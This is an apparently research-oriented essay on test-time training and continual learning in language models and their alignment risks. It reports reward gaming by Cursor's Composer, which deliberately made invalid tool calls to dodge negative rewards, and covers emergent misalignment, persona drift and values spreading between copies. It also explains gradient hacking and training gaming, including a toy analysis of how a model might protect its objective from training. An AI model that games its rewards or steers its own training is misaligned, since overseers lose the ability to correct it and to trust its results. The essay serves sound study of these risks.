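When the outer loop trains on a fixed collection of texts, the network's predictions don't affect which tokens come next. The outer loop does reward a kind of foresight, because it adjusts the slow weights so that what the memory stores now lowers the loss on much later tokens. But an early update can affect those later losses only through the network's own memory.

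Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if some behavior would improve performance, and *revealed* if the learner would pick up that behavior with enough training. During training on fixed text, the incentive to change the text is absent. In use, the network's outputs can affect what it reads, so the incentive may be present, but it isn't revealed because the slow weights are frozen and no outer loop is training them. Outer training on recorded episodes, as in Decision Titan, doesn't reveal it either.

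This removes one source of goals but does not prove that none can arise. A commenter on *Partial Agency* describes a model that comes to care about the loss value that the training program stores in the computer's memory. It would answer questions well until it found a way to overwrite that value. According to a reply, this is unlikely because the goal requires a complicated model of the computer, and training should find simpler goals first. If such a goal did arise, it would be in the slow weights, and a memory layer's reconstruction loss would neither cause nor prevent it.

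Outer training on reward differs because actions change what happens next, and the outer loop credits them for those effects. Treutlein and Hudson point out that even the training method can matter. A forecaster trained on the same score with policy gradients, a common method in reinforcement learning, would move toward the performative optimum. In the price example, its forecast would move to 4.4 instead of 2.

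In 2016, *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, by Wang and colleagues, and *RL²*, by Duan and colleagues, described recurrent agents that learned a reinforcement learning procedure. An outer loop trained the network on many related tasks, such as choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts, and the network received its last action and reward as part of its input. The learned procedure ran in the hidden state, which kept track of what had happened so far, and the agent went from trying out the machines to playing the better one.

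These agents have a goal about the world in a stronger sense than the forecaster with c frozen at 1.2. If an agent gets a new pair of machines in which the other machine pays more, its trained network learns to play that machine without any change to its slow weights.

A reconstruction memory could support an agent of this kind. Suppose the key identifies a machine and the value is its payout. A delta-rule memory with β = 1/2 moves its stored number halfway toward each new payout. If the left machine pays 4 twice, the memory goes from 0 to 2 and then to 3. Reinforcement learning programs often use this update to estimate how good an action is. The inner loss does not reward large payouts, but outer training on reward could train the slow weights to choose the machine with the larger stored number. If the left machine then stopped paying, the agent would switch to the right one once the left's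 stored number fell below the right's, so the network would pursue payouts even though its only inner loss was a reconstruction loss.

This matters for language models because their developers no longer train them only to predict text. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes reinforcement learning as essential to the long chains of reasoning in models such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1. If developers use reinforcement learning to train a hybrid model with delta-rule layers, reward shapes the keys, the values and the layers that read the memory, while the formula for the inner loss stays the same.

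### Test-time methods with a reward as the inner objective

Some test-time methods replace reconstruction with a reward. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), a language model answers each question 64 times, and the most common answer serves as the label. Reinforcement learning then makes responses that match this label more likely. The method updates the model's ordinary weights over many passes through the same questions. It raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 12.9 to 40.2 without access to the correct answers. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same model's score fell from 29.1 to 27.7.

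TTRL scores the model's outputs by how well they agree with each other, not by whether they are correct. If the most common answer is wrong, its share of the vote grows with each round of training, as *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that more votes do not solve this. If a question has two possible answers and the model gets it right 40% of the time, the paper's formula gives a probability of at least 73% that the majority of 65 votes is wrong. With 1,001 votes, a wrong majority is practically certain. The paper adds that one generally cannot detect a wrong majority without outside supervision.

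TTRL is therefore closer to the tracking forecaster than its use of reinforcement learning suggests. Each update treats the majority answer as fixed, although that answer comes from the same weights that the update changes. The reward depends only on the model's own answers, so a high reward does not require any particular event outside the model.

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja et al., 2026) uses a reward that does depend on outside events. Its method, TTT-Discover, continues to train a language model on a single problem, such as making a GPU program run faster. In each of 50 steps, the model writes 512 solutions, the system scores them, and reinforcement learning updates the model. For GPU programs, faster programs get a higher reward.

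Because only the best solution matters, the training objective favors high rewards more strongly than ordinary reinforcement learning does. It weights each solution by e^(βR), where R is its reward, divided by the average of e^(βR) over all the solutions. With two solutions that earn rewards of 1 and 2, the better one gets a weight of 1.46 at β = 1 and 1.99 at β = 5, out of a total of 2.

The method cost about $500 per problem. It produced a program that ran in 2,198 microseconds on an Nvidia A100 chip, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry. It also lowered the best known upper bound in Erdős' minimum overlap problem from 0.380924 to 0.380876.

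This inner loop favors outputs based on what happens after the model writes them. If the reward favored slow programs, the same procedure would train the model to write slow programs. The model and its inner loop together therefore have a goal about the world, though it covers only the score on one problem.

The gradient also credits each attempt only with its own score. The system stores earlier solutions and uses some as starting points for new attempts, but a mediocre solution that later leads to an excellent one gets no extra credit from the gradient. A separate search rule accounts for this by ranking each stored solution partly by the best result that has come from it.

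The goal does not depend on updating the weights of the model that writes the solutions. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) trains only a small model that suggests high-level changes. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, kept the TTT-Discover framework but replaced its weight updates with an evolving memory. This gave better results on all five mathematical tasks tested and used about 83–85% less computation. The systems store what they learn in different places, but they all use the score on the problem to decide which solutions to build on.

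## When the whole network trains on the text it reads and writes

End-to-end TTT changes a language model's ordinary weights while the model reads, whereas TTRL and TTT-Discover change them in a separate round of training on selected problems. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, by Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, drops the TTT layer's reconstruction loss and the keys and values used in that loss. Instead, the network predicts each next token and takes gradient steps on its prediction error, as it did in pretraining.

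### Starting weights that expect to change

Tandon and colleagues introduce the method with a deliberately crippled Transformer that has no attention layers. It can guess the next token only from the current one, because it keeps no record of anything earlier. Gradient steps give it a record:

ℓₜ(W) = −log p(xₜ | xₜ₋₁; W)

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η ∇ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the network gave to the token xₜ. The step that improves the prediction of the second token from the first stores some information about both tokens in the weights.

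Dynamic evaluation, the older method of fine-tuning a language model on the text it is predicting, uses the same update steps as end-to-end TTT but starts from ordinary weights. Those weights were trained to minimize the average of ℓₜ(W₀), the loss on each token with the weights held fixed. In the toy example, dynamic evaluation was only slightly better than not learning from the text. End-to-end TTT instead trains W₀ to minimize the average of ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁), the loss on each token after the model has learned from the tokens before it. With these starting weights, the network without attention predicted almost as well as one with full attention on texts of 128 tokens.

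For longer texts and larger models, the full method takes one gradient step per 1,000 tokens, because a step after every token is slow and one unusual token can produce an extreme gradient. The weights don't change within each batch, so the network also needs attention over a sliding window of the last 8,000 tokens.

A Transformer is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer and a feed-forward network that processes every position separately. The inner loop updates only the feed-forward networks in the last quarter of the blocks. Updating the attention layers as well made the outer loop unstable. Each updated block also has a second feed-forward network that stays frozen, to protect what the model learned in pretraining. In a model with 24 blocks, updating only the last three was not enough to make good use of longer contexts, and updating twelve was no better than updating six.

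Tandon and colleagues measured the effect of the new loss by modifying LaCT's key-value binding design step by step, in models with 760 million parameters. Window attention alone had a test loss of 2.827. Adding LaCT's memory lowered it to 2.818, and replacing the reconstruction loss with next-token prediction lowered it further, to 2.806. The attention window covered the whole text in these tests, so the gain did not come from remembering text outside the window.

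### Good prediction without recall

The largest models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 164 billion tokens. As the context grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, end-to-end TTT's test loss stayed lower than full attention's by a small, steady margin, while Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet fell behind. At 128,000 tokens, end-to-end TTT also processed the prompt 2.7 times as fast as full attention. NVIDIA's *Reimagining LLM Memory*, a post about the same work, reports a speedup of 35 times at 2 million tokens. The method's weak point is training, which was 3.4 times slower than ordinary training on texts of 8,000 tokens because it requires computing gradients of gradients.

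Most of this lead comes from early tokens, and it already appears in the first 1,000, before the inner loop has taken a step, so memory does not explain all of it. Tandon and colleagues suggest that an ordinary model's weights have to suit every position in a long text, whereas the weights of a model that trains as it reads only have to suit the current batch, because later steps will adapt them to later text.

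The models did far worse when they had to find one item in 128,000 tokens of irrelevant text:

| Item to find | Full attention | End-to-end TTT | Window attention, no inner loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Number | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Long random identifier | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

An 8,000-token window covers a sixteenth of such a text, so a model that finds the passkey only when it lies inside the window would score about 0.06, as end-to-end TTT did. The gradient steps apparently stored nothing usable about the passkey. They improve the prediction of ordinary text, so they must store something more general, perhaps its subject, its style or the way its characters talk. Although this kind of memory stores facts poorly, it might store a manner of behaving quite well.

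### Memories that aim one token ahead

Other designs describe their inner loss in similar terms but use a different one. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a ByteDance project, uses the last matrix of existing feed-forward networks as fast weights, so it can add an inner loop to an already trained model. The paper compares two copies of Qwen3-4B given the same 35 billion tokens of further training, one with the inner loop and one without. On RULER, a set of long-context tests, the copy with the loop scored 78.7 against 74.3 at 64,000 tokens and 77.0 against 74.8 at 128,000. The inner objective is a dot product, as in LaCT, and its target is a learned mixture of the embeddings of nearby tokens, including upcoming ones. The paper describes this objective as aligned with next-token prediction, but the update adds the target to the memory whatever the model predicted,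 so a word the model predicted with near certainty can change the weights as much as one it gave almost no probability. This is still a key-value memory, with values that include information about upcoming tokens. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) is similar despite its title, since it writes the model's internal state at the next position into the fast weights.

### The pretraining loss in a trained assistant

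Unlike a TTT layer, end-to-end TTT computes its loss from the network's final output, using the same formula as pretraining. Through pretraining on that loss, the model gained its knowledge of facts and grammar and its ability to write in many characters' voices. A further gradient step on the loss can alter any of these, to the extent that the updated blocks contribute to them.

In the 2019 paper's terms, the mesa-optimizer's objective is now the same as the base objective. This is less reassuring than it would be if developers wanted only a text predictor. They usually train the model further to be an assistant, using examples of good answers and reward, so an inner loop that kept using the pretraining loss would be pursuing an objective that later training had partly overridden. Suppose this later training has taught a model to answer insults politely. If it then reads a long transcript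 in which people answer insults with worse insults, its politeness makes the transcript harder to predict, and the gradient steps will weaken that politeness. Developers could perhaps train the starting weights to resist such changes. Tandon and colleagues worked only with base models, which have not been trained as assistants.

The steps still have no goal about the world because, like a TTT layer's steps, they take the tokens as given. They differ from a TTT layer's steps in which part of the network they can change.

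### Gradient steps on the model's own writing

When the model writes, it trains on its own tokens in batches of 1,000, taking a step as each batch fills and then continuing with the new weights. A model that writes 8,000 tokens therefore trains on its own text seven times before it finishes.

One might expect such a loop to amplify whatever the model already tends to do. On average it does not, provided the model draws each token from its own probabilities. The average gradient of the loss is then

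−Σ p(x) ∇log p(x) = −Σ ∇p(x) = −∇(Σ p(x)) = 0

because the probabilities always add up to one. Suppose the model writes "agree" with probability 0.8 and "disagree" with probability 0.2, and the step size is 1. A step after "agree" raises the log-odds of agreeing by 0.2, and a step after "disagree" lowers them by 0.8. The model writes "agree" four times as often, so the two effects cancel.

But they cancel only across many texts. In a single text, the probability of "agree" moves to 0.83 or 0.64, and the model makes its next choice using that new probability. The model could therefore drift toward whatever it wrote early on, in a direction that varies between conversations.

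Most systems also do not sample from the model's unmodified distribution. Tandon and colleagues kept only the most likely tokens that together covered 95% of the probability. A model that gives "agree" a probability of 0.96 would then write it every time, and each training step would raise its log-odds by 0.04 with nothing to offset the increase. This would strengthen the model's existing habits without changing their direction. The model does not write user messages or tool results, however, so their average gradient need not be zero, and training on them could move the weights in a new direction.

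The outer loop trained on existing texts, so it did not prepare the starting weights for training on the model's own writing. In the only test so far, which was limited, Tandon and colleagues gave their models 8,000 tokens from books and had them write 8,000 more. A separate language model found the continuations from end-to-end TTT easier to predict than those from full attention, and the researchers read about 20 samples and found them reasonable. So a handful of steps on its own writing did not make the model's text incoherent. The test was not designed to show whether the model's attitudes changed.

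Some researchers want to use this kind of training deliberately. Tandon and colleagues propose training a model on its own filtered or rephrased version of what it reads, to keep misleading input out of the weights. *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) takes next-token gradient steps on several attempts at a question and then draws the answer from the updated model. If developers trained such a system on reward, the outer loop could favor text that is useful because of how it changes the weights of the model that wrote it. This would resemble training gaming in one respect, since the model's outputs would shape its own later training, but the model would not need to understand or want that.

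### Narrow training with broad effects

Experiments with ordinary fine-tuning show that next-token training on narrow material can change a model's dispositions, here meaning tendencies that appear across many situations, such as a tendency to deceive. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests whose answers contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

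In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI with wrong advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery. Training on correct advice had no such effect. Mild misalignment appeared when only a quarter of the health answers were wrong, though with code it took three quarters.

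To explain this, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into many features. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters in pretraining, and that a bad character makes bad advice more likely. Gradient descent can therefore lower the loss on bad advice by strengthening the character, which also makes the character's other behavior more likely.

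If this is right, end-to-end TTT could produce the same effect. It reduces the same kind of loss, and a long text by a malicious writer is easier to predict if the model leans toward a malicious character. This adaptation is useful when the text is a novel, but it would be a problem if the model had to answer a user's question with the same fast weights.

However, the kind of text seems to matter. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, first produced emergent misalignment in four open models, so that 17% to 35% of their answers to a set of open questions were misaligned. They then searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features responsible, and found many stories of villains and domination. Training on human-written documents of this kind, reformatted as answers to questions, produced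 at most 4.6% misaligned answers, and in that case about a third of all answers were incoherent. Training on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote based on the same documents produced up to 10.8% misaligned answers, with few incoherent answers.

Vetter and colleagues could not tell whether the question-and-answer format or the machine-written phrasing caused the difference. Either way, their result suggests that training on a dark novel is less likely to change an assistant than training on a long record of bad answers. An assistant's own replies in a conversation have both the format and the phrasing.

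### Stories about AI as training data

A model might also pick up dispositions from descriptions of how AI systems behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They added synthetic documents, about 1% of the training data, in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice and acts well or badly. They then asked the models, in the role of an AI assistant, to choose between two actions in similar situations. In one question, the model chooses whether to build a successor that is loyal to its developers or to the model's own values.

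| Training data | Misaligned choices, questions related to the documents (%) | Misaligned choices, other questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Most text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9 | 6 |

The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones, which made no difference on questions without matching documents. The benefit of the good examples survived further training as an assistant, but the harm from the bad ones reversed, and the model that had read about misaligned AI then made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues also found that adding the documents only near the end of pretraining, which takes comparatively little text, worked about as well as adding them throughout. However, choosing between two written options is a simple test, and these models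 were too weak for more realistic ones.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tried the documents on a stronger model, similar in size to o4-mini, and followed them with reasoning training. On the original questions, the models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. In chat tests, the models trained on good and bad examples mostly scored alike, and both did as well as or better than a model that had seen neither. In agent tests, the three did not differ significantly on average. The researchers guess that documents of either sort make alignment more prominent to the model, which may help it learn good behavior later. The documents therefore changed how the model answered questions much like those in the documents, with little sign that they changed its behavior elsewhere.

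### One context compared with a training set

All these experiments used more text than a single context holds:

| Training | Amount of text | Contexts of 128,000 tokens it would fill |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end TTT on one long context | 128,000 tokens | 1 |
| Fine-tuning by Vetter and colleagues | 5,400 examples | about 8, if an example averages 200 tokens |
| OpenAI's added documents | 340 million tokens | about 2,700 |
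| Documents added by Tice and colleagues | 5.5 billion tokens | about 43,000 |

The work on stories about AI is a poor guide to the effect of a single reading, because Tice and colleagues' dataset contained about 2,800 different documents for each test question it related to, or roughly 16 full contexts on one theme.

Emergent misalignment is a closer match. Vetter and colleagues trained on each example only once, so the effect does not depend on repeating the same text. They did repeat a pattern, because every example showed an assistant giving harmful advice. With 16 examples per step, they took about 340 gradient steps, compared with about 128 for end-to-end TTT on a full context. A real context usually mixes many subjects and attitudes, so its gradients would partly cancel. A long session in which an agent repeatedly makes the same kind of mistake would be closer to the experiment.

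Changing a disposition back can take very little training data. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had learned from insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well. The 120 examples would fit easily into one context, but returning a model to behavior it learned over a long period of training is probably easier than moving it away from that behavior.

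Restricting the updates to a few blocks offers little protection by itself. Wang and colleagues report that another group produced emergent misalignment with an adapter that made the simplest possible change to a single weight matrix. The frozen second network in each updated block might help, but Tandon and colleagues added it to preserve knowledge and did not test its effect on behavior. Each step in end-to-end TTT may also have a larger effect than a step in fine-tuning, because the outer loop trains the starting weights so that a few steps improve prediction.

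The fast weights reset after each text, so a changed disposition would last only as long as the conversation unless someone kept the updates. It could still do damage in that time. *Test-Time Training Undermines Existing Safety Guardrails* (2026) reports that updating a model's weights at test time can weaken its safety training.

### A test of dispositions in end-to-end TTT

No published study appears to have measured dispositions in an end-to-end TTT model. The existing results cover prediction, retrieval and speed in base models, which do not yet have an assistant's stable way of responding that could be compared before and after test-time training.

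Such a measurement would need a baseline, because the behavior of ordinary models changes over a conversation even though their weights stay fixed. *ContextEcho* (2026) found that long coding sessions shifted the persona of most of the 23 models it tested, and that compacting the context did not reliably reset it. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), models kept their usual persona in coding and writing conversations but drifted from it in conversations about emotional problems or AI self-awareness. Vetter and colleagues cite work in which narrow examples in a prompt were enough to cause emergent misalignment.

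The sliding window lets researchers separate the two effects. They could train an end-to-end TTT model as an assistant and have it work through 100,000 tokens of subtly harmful advice. They would then copy only the fast weights into a new conversation, leaving the attention window empty, and ask unrelated questions. A second copy of the model, given the same amount of good advice, would serve as the control. Any difference in the answers would have to come from the gradient steps. Given OpenAI's results with synthetic documents, the test should also include tasks in which the model acts, since a changed answer to a question about power does not establish that the model would seek power.

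## What changes when the learned weights persist

If the provider of an assistant with TTT layers saved the fast weights at the end of each conversation and loaded them at the start of the next, a small change in behavior could grow over months. If the provider gave the same weights to every user, the change would also reach people who did not cause it. Resetting the fast weights after each text prevents both. The reset also matters for goals, because selection can produce goals that nobody wrote down, as it did in evolution and as Hubinger and colleagues feared it would in training.

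### What selection requires

Selection requires variation in how versions behave, a criterion that makes some versions more likely to survive, and retention, which means the next round starts from the survivors.

Each text leaves a TTT layer with different fast weights, but the reset discards these differences. If one text happened to put the memory into a state that made the assistant keep users talking, that conversation would run longer, but the next one would begin from the same starting weights, so the state would not become more common. Only the outer loop's changes to the slow weights and the starting weights accumulate, and ordinary outer training ends before anyone uses the model.

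As a simplified example, suppose the memory holds one number for how readily the assistant agrees. It starts at 0, and each conversation with a user who likes agreement moves it a tenth of the way toward 1. If the memory resets after each conversation, every conversation with this user ends at 0.1. If the provider keeps the number for this user, it reaches 0.65 after ten conversations and 0.99 after fifty. If the provider merges all users' updates into a shared model, and 60% of users pull the number toward 1 while 40% pull it toward −1, it settles at 0.2 for everyone, including new users.

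Updates can accumulate in the weights without any selection. Selection occurs if users tend to reset an assistant that contradicts them and keep one that flatters them. Flattering copies will then become more common, even if no gradient step ever rewarded flattery. A provider that merges updates, tests the result and deploys it only if it does well also meets all the conditions for selection.

Some people want weights that persist for one user or one company. Gwern (2025), in *Guardian Angels*, proposes personal models that learn through dynamic evaluation and try to emulate their user's values, to amplify the user rather than replace them. Samuel Knoche's essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* imagines companies paying for a model that keeps training on their code, internal documents and messages. The main obstacle is cost, because a server normally runs many users' requests through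 the same weights at once, and separate weights for each user make this much less efficient.

Saving a current model's fast weights might preserve little, because the outer loop trained the forget gates on one text at a time. If a gate keeps 99.9% of the memory at each token, less than 0.01% of the old content is left after 10,000 tokens. Lasting memory requires a part of the network that changes more slowly.

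### Memory blocks that update at different speeds

The nearest published design is the part of the Hope architecture that Behrouz and colleagues call a continuum memory system. In a Transformer, attention adapts at every token, while the feed-forward networks never change after training. Hope fills the gap between these extremes with a chain of feed-forward blocks:

y = MLP_k(… MLP₂(MLP₁(x)))

Each block adds up the gradients over a chunk of its own length and then takes a single step. With chunk lengths of 512, 2,048 and 8,192 tokens, a text of 8,192 tokens would update the three blocks 16 times, 4 times and once, respectively. In language modeling these steps reduce the next-token loss, so this part of Hope resembles end-to-end TTT more than it resembles a reconstruction memory.

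When a fast block overwrites information, a slower block may still hold it, and the fast block can also recover it through its starting weights. In one version of the design, each faster block periodically restarts from weights learned by the next slower level, which optimizes them so that the faster block performs well. The slower level is then an outer loop for the faster one. If that loop kept running while people used the model, the model would contain its own selection process, with no developer choosing between versions.

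Behrouz and colleagues tested retention by having models learn Manchu and Kalamang in context and translate phrases from each into English. They added the new blocks to a Llama model with ordinary attention and compared it with an attention-only model. When the models learned one language at a time, the versions with extra blocks did at least as well as the attention-only model. When the models learned both languages in sequence, the attention-only model's performance fell almost to its pretrained level. Each additional block reduced this drop, and the model with three blocks came close to the scores the attention-only model achieved when learning one language at a time.

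This is evidence that slower blocks protect earlier learning from later learning, but it covers only two languages, not months of use or many users. Behrouz and colleagues write that catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old knowledge as it learns something new, is not "solved" in general. They see forgetting as a natural result of limited capacity.

### A coding model that trains on its users' reactions

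No deployed model appears to carry the fast weights of a TTT layer from one user's text to another's. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (January 2026), continual learning at scale had not yet reached frontier models. But at least one company already merges what its models learn during use into shared weights.

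*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor does this with its coding model, Composer. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, turns their reactions into rewards and updates all the model's weights. It then tests the new version and deploys it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours. For its earlier code-completion model, Tab, Cursor reported needing 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a version and collect data for the next training step.

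Composer is trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, repeated without a final version, and has no TTT-style inner loop. This process still satisfies the conditions for selection. Unlike in pretraining, the model's behavior affects the data for its next update, which matters for goals. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues, an outer loop with this property led learners to change their own future data.

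Something similar happened when Cursor trained Composer. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which the model made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. According to Jackson and colleagues, Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid negative rewards. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write.

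The evidence doesn't show that Composer did this deliberately. Suppose Composer succeeds at a type of task 20% of the time, with a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure. A proper attempt then averages −0.6, while a broken call that is discarded has the same effect on training as a reward of 0. The updates therefore shift probability from proper attempts to broken calls. If broken calls also receive −1, the shift reverses. Composer's outputs did influence its training, but this explanation doesn't require the model to know anything about how Cursor selects examples.

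### Training gaming and gradient hacking

Training gaming requires a model to represent the process that updates it and to have goals that steering this process would advance. When the memory resets, steering achieves little, because any change to the fast weights lasts only until the end of the text. Persistent weights make steering worthwhile for a model whose goals extend to later conversations.

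The most extreme form is gradient hacking, a term Hubinger introduced in a 2019 post, *Gradient hacking*, for a deceptively aligned model that acts to make gradient descent update it in a particular way. The model might check whether its objective has changed and fail badly if it has. Any small change to the objective would then raise the loss, so gradient descent would not change it. Hubinger expected training to remove the check if it ever made the model fail, so the model would have to avoid ever failing this way.

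A small calculation illustrates how hard that is. Let θ be the model's objective, where the model wants to keep θ at 0 but training would prefer 1, and let c be the strength of the check:

L = (θ − 1)² + c|θ|

If c is 3, moving θ slightly above 0 raises the loss, so the check works. But the slope of the loss with respect to c is |θ|, so gradient descent lowers c whenever θ is not exactly 0. Because the steps are finite, θ keeps jumping back and forth across 0, and each jump weakens the check a little. With a step size of 0.01, c falls below 2 after roughly 5,000 steps. The check is then too weak to hold θ near 0, and θ moves toward 1. The model would need a second mechanism to protect the check, and training would act on that mechanism too.

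This toy model is far simpler than a neural network, but researchers who tried to build gradient hackers by hand also had trouble. *Obstacles to gradient hacking* (2021) summarizes a long group discussion that produced neither a good example nor a proof that none exists. Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023) reports similar failures, but notes that they might reflect a lack of creativity. *3 levels of threat obfuscation* (2023) calls it "very likely" that AI systems will play along with training to get good results, but considers gradient hacking less likely in early powerful systems.

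Gradient hacking is hard largely because the model has to protect some weights while gradient descent can change all of them. A model that keeps learning from its own outputs can influence its next update more easily, by choosing what to write. Hubinger's remedy for gradient hacking is to run interpretability tools throughout training, not just at the end. For a model that keeps learning, they would have to run for as long as it is in use.

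*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes an open model with 27 billion parameters that edits its own weights without gradients, keeps the edits and improves over eight sessions. Researchers asked the model to do this, so the result is evidence that a model can represent and steer its own updates, but not that one would do so for its own reasons.

### Steering the updates as normal operation

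*Thoughts on gradient hacking* (2021) describes gradient hacking as a model "deliberately thinking in ways which guide gradient descent" in directions that serve the model's goals. In a TTT layer, the slow weights always guide the inner learner's gradient descent, because they determine its examples and step sizes.

A learned step size can look exactly like gradient hacking from the outside. Suppose a log shows that a network barely updates its memory when it reads criticism of its earlier answers. The network might be protecting a goal, or outer-loop training may have produced a small step size for such passages because they seldom help to predict later text.

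A better indication of intent is whether the network's behavior depends on the consequences of the update. Researchers could give a model the same conversation twice, truthfully telling it once that the updates will persist and once that they will disappear. If the model answered differently, in a way that preserved some later behavior, it would be treating its own training as something to influence. A control would need an equally long statement about something unrelated, since any change to a prompt can change the answers.

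The test becomes relevant when a provider trains the slow weights on reward and lets the fast weights persist. The outer loop can then favor slow weights that write to memory whatever increases reward later, for example the next month.

### Alignment methods that assume frozen weights

Knoche argues that persistent learning undermines a basic assumption of current alignment work, that a model's weights stay fixed after developers have shaped its behavior in training and tested it for release. Guaranteeing that a fixed model behaves safely on every input is already hard. Knoche considers the problem qualitatively harder for a model that changes its own weights in use, because verification has no clear end point.

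Learning may also change the concepts that safety training relied on. If a model starts to classify "deception" or "harm" differently, it may stop refusing a request it used to refuse, even though nothing has directly weakened its tendency to refuse harmful requests.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of a coding assistant that updates on user satisfaction. When it refuses a request, some users push back, saying they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. The assistant learns that pushback usually comes from legitimate users, and its threshold for refusing gradually shifts. An evaluation from before its release then no longer describes it, even though no one has attacked it.

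The initiative suggests limiting how far a model may drift from its tested state, logging what it learns, monitoring it continuously, and separating the stable parts that encode safe behavior from the parts that learn. Explicit inner loops already provide some of this separation because the slow weights stay fixed, and a provider can measure how far the fast weights have moved from their starting point. But this distance is only a rough guide to behavior, because even a very simple change to the weights can cause emergent misalignment.

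One commenter, who wrote an earlier essay on memory and alignment, told Knoche they had become somewhat more optimistic about aligning models that keep learning, though still not very optimistic. They suggest fine-tuning on carefully selected parts of a model's experience, perhaps in a removable add-on that leaves the original weights intact. Another commenter doubts that the architecture is the main obstacle, because books and documents rarely show someone failing, getting feedback and improving, so a Titans model trained on them may never have learned to learn this way.

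### How values could change during use

The most detailed treatment so far is a sequence of Alignment Forum posts from the research group Aether. Its June 2026 post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, describes several ways a model's values might change after release.

One change is that developers lose control over how training generalizes. They can choose training tasks with alignment in mind, but a model that learns on the job is trained on whatever the job rewards. The post compares this to people who become less honest about their hours because they bill by the hour. It also cites an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI. Composer's broken tool calls are a more concrete example of a job rewarding something its designers did not want, although they concern a habit rather than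 a value.

Value systematization is Richard Ngo's term for the process in which an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. For example, people who start from ordinary moral intuitions and end up caring mainly about total welfare have gone through it. A model might do the same when its goals of being helpful, honest and harmless conflict, or when it changes its mind about what consciousness is. If it remembers its conclusions, they can affect every later conversation.

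Other researchers disagree with the Aether researchers about how likely this is. An agent can think about how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worth reaching, and developers might train it not to ask. The post answers that an agent has to question its subgoals to plan well, so it will form the habit of questioning goals anyway. That seems right about subgoals, but, as the post partly concedes, it does not establish that the habit will extend to the agent's highest goals.

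Values might also spread between copies of a model. Some chatbot personas have already persuaded users to post prompts that bring out the same persona elsewhere. Copies that share a memory or weight updates would not need people to do this for them. The post relies on Alex Mallen's argument that values favoring long-term influence are especially likely to spread, since they give a model a reason to pass them on. Because the copies vary and the shared memory retains what they write, selection would favor the values that cause the most writing, even though no one chose that criterion.

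These routes could reinforce each other. An agent might pick up a bad habit while deployed, turn it into a general principle through reflection, and then pass the principle on. So far the evidence is mostly analogy and argument, because no model yet learns so effectively while in use.

Until now, safety measures have had the advantage of coming last. Persistence also removes that advantage, because the model keeps learning after they are applied. Developers could filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data, but the model may acquire it later. Evaluators could give a model an artificial memory before release, but months of connected experience would be hard to imitate.

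### Bounded, legible updates and grounds for optimism

According to the Aether post, all of these risks are much worse if updates are unbounded and opaque. Updates are unbounded if they can take the model arbitrarily far from the version that developers tested, and opaque if people cannot read what the model learned. When a coding agent keeps notes in a text file, people can read them, delete a bad one, or notice that the agent has written itself a new principle.

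A saved neural memory would be opaque, because its keys and values have no labels. The design determines how much the memory could change the model. The fast weights are a tiny share of Qwen3.8's parameters, whereas most of Hope's parameters can change. In each case, a provider could keep the starting weights and restore them later, but this would erase everything the model had learned since, good or bad.

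The Aether researchers think companies are somewhat unlikely to publicly release models with unbounded, opaque updates, especially if text notes are enough for most office work. They are less sure about models that companies use internally for difficult research. They quote Byrnes, who doubts that language models can keep inventing new fields on their own and thinks they would have to update their weights to do so. Open-weight models with unbounded updates could also pressure other developers to follow. Text also has a weakness, since an agent can copy a file describing its personality more easily than it can steal a model's weights.

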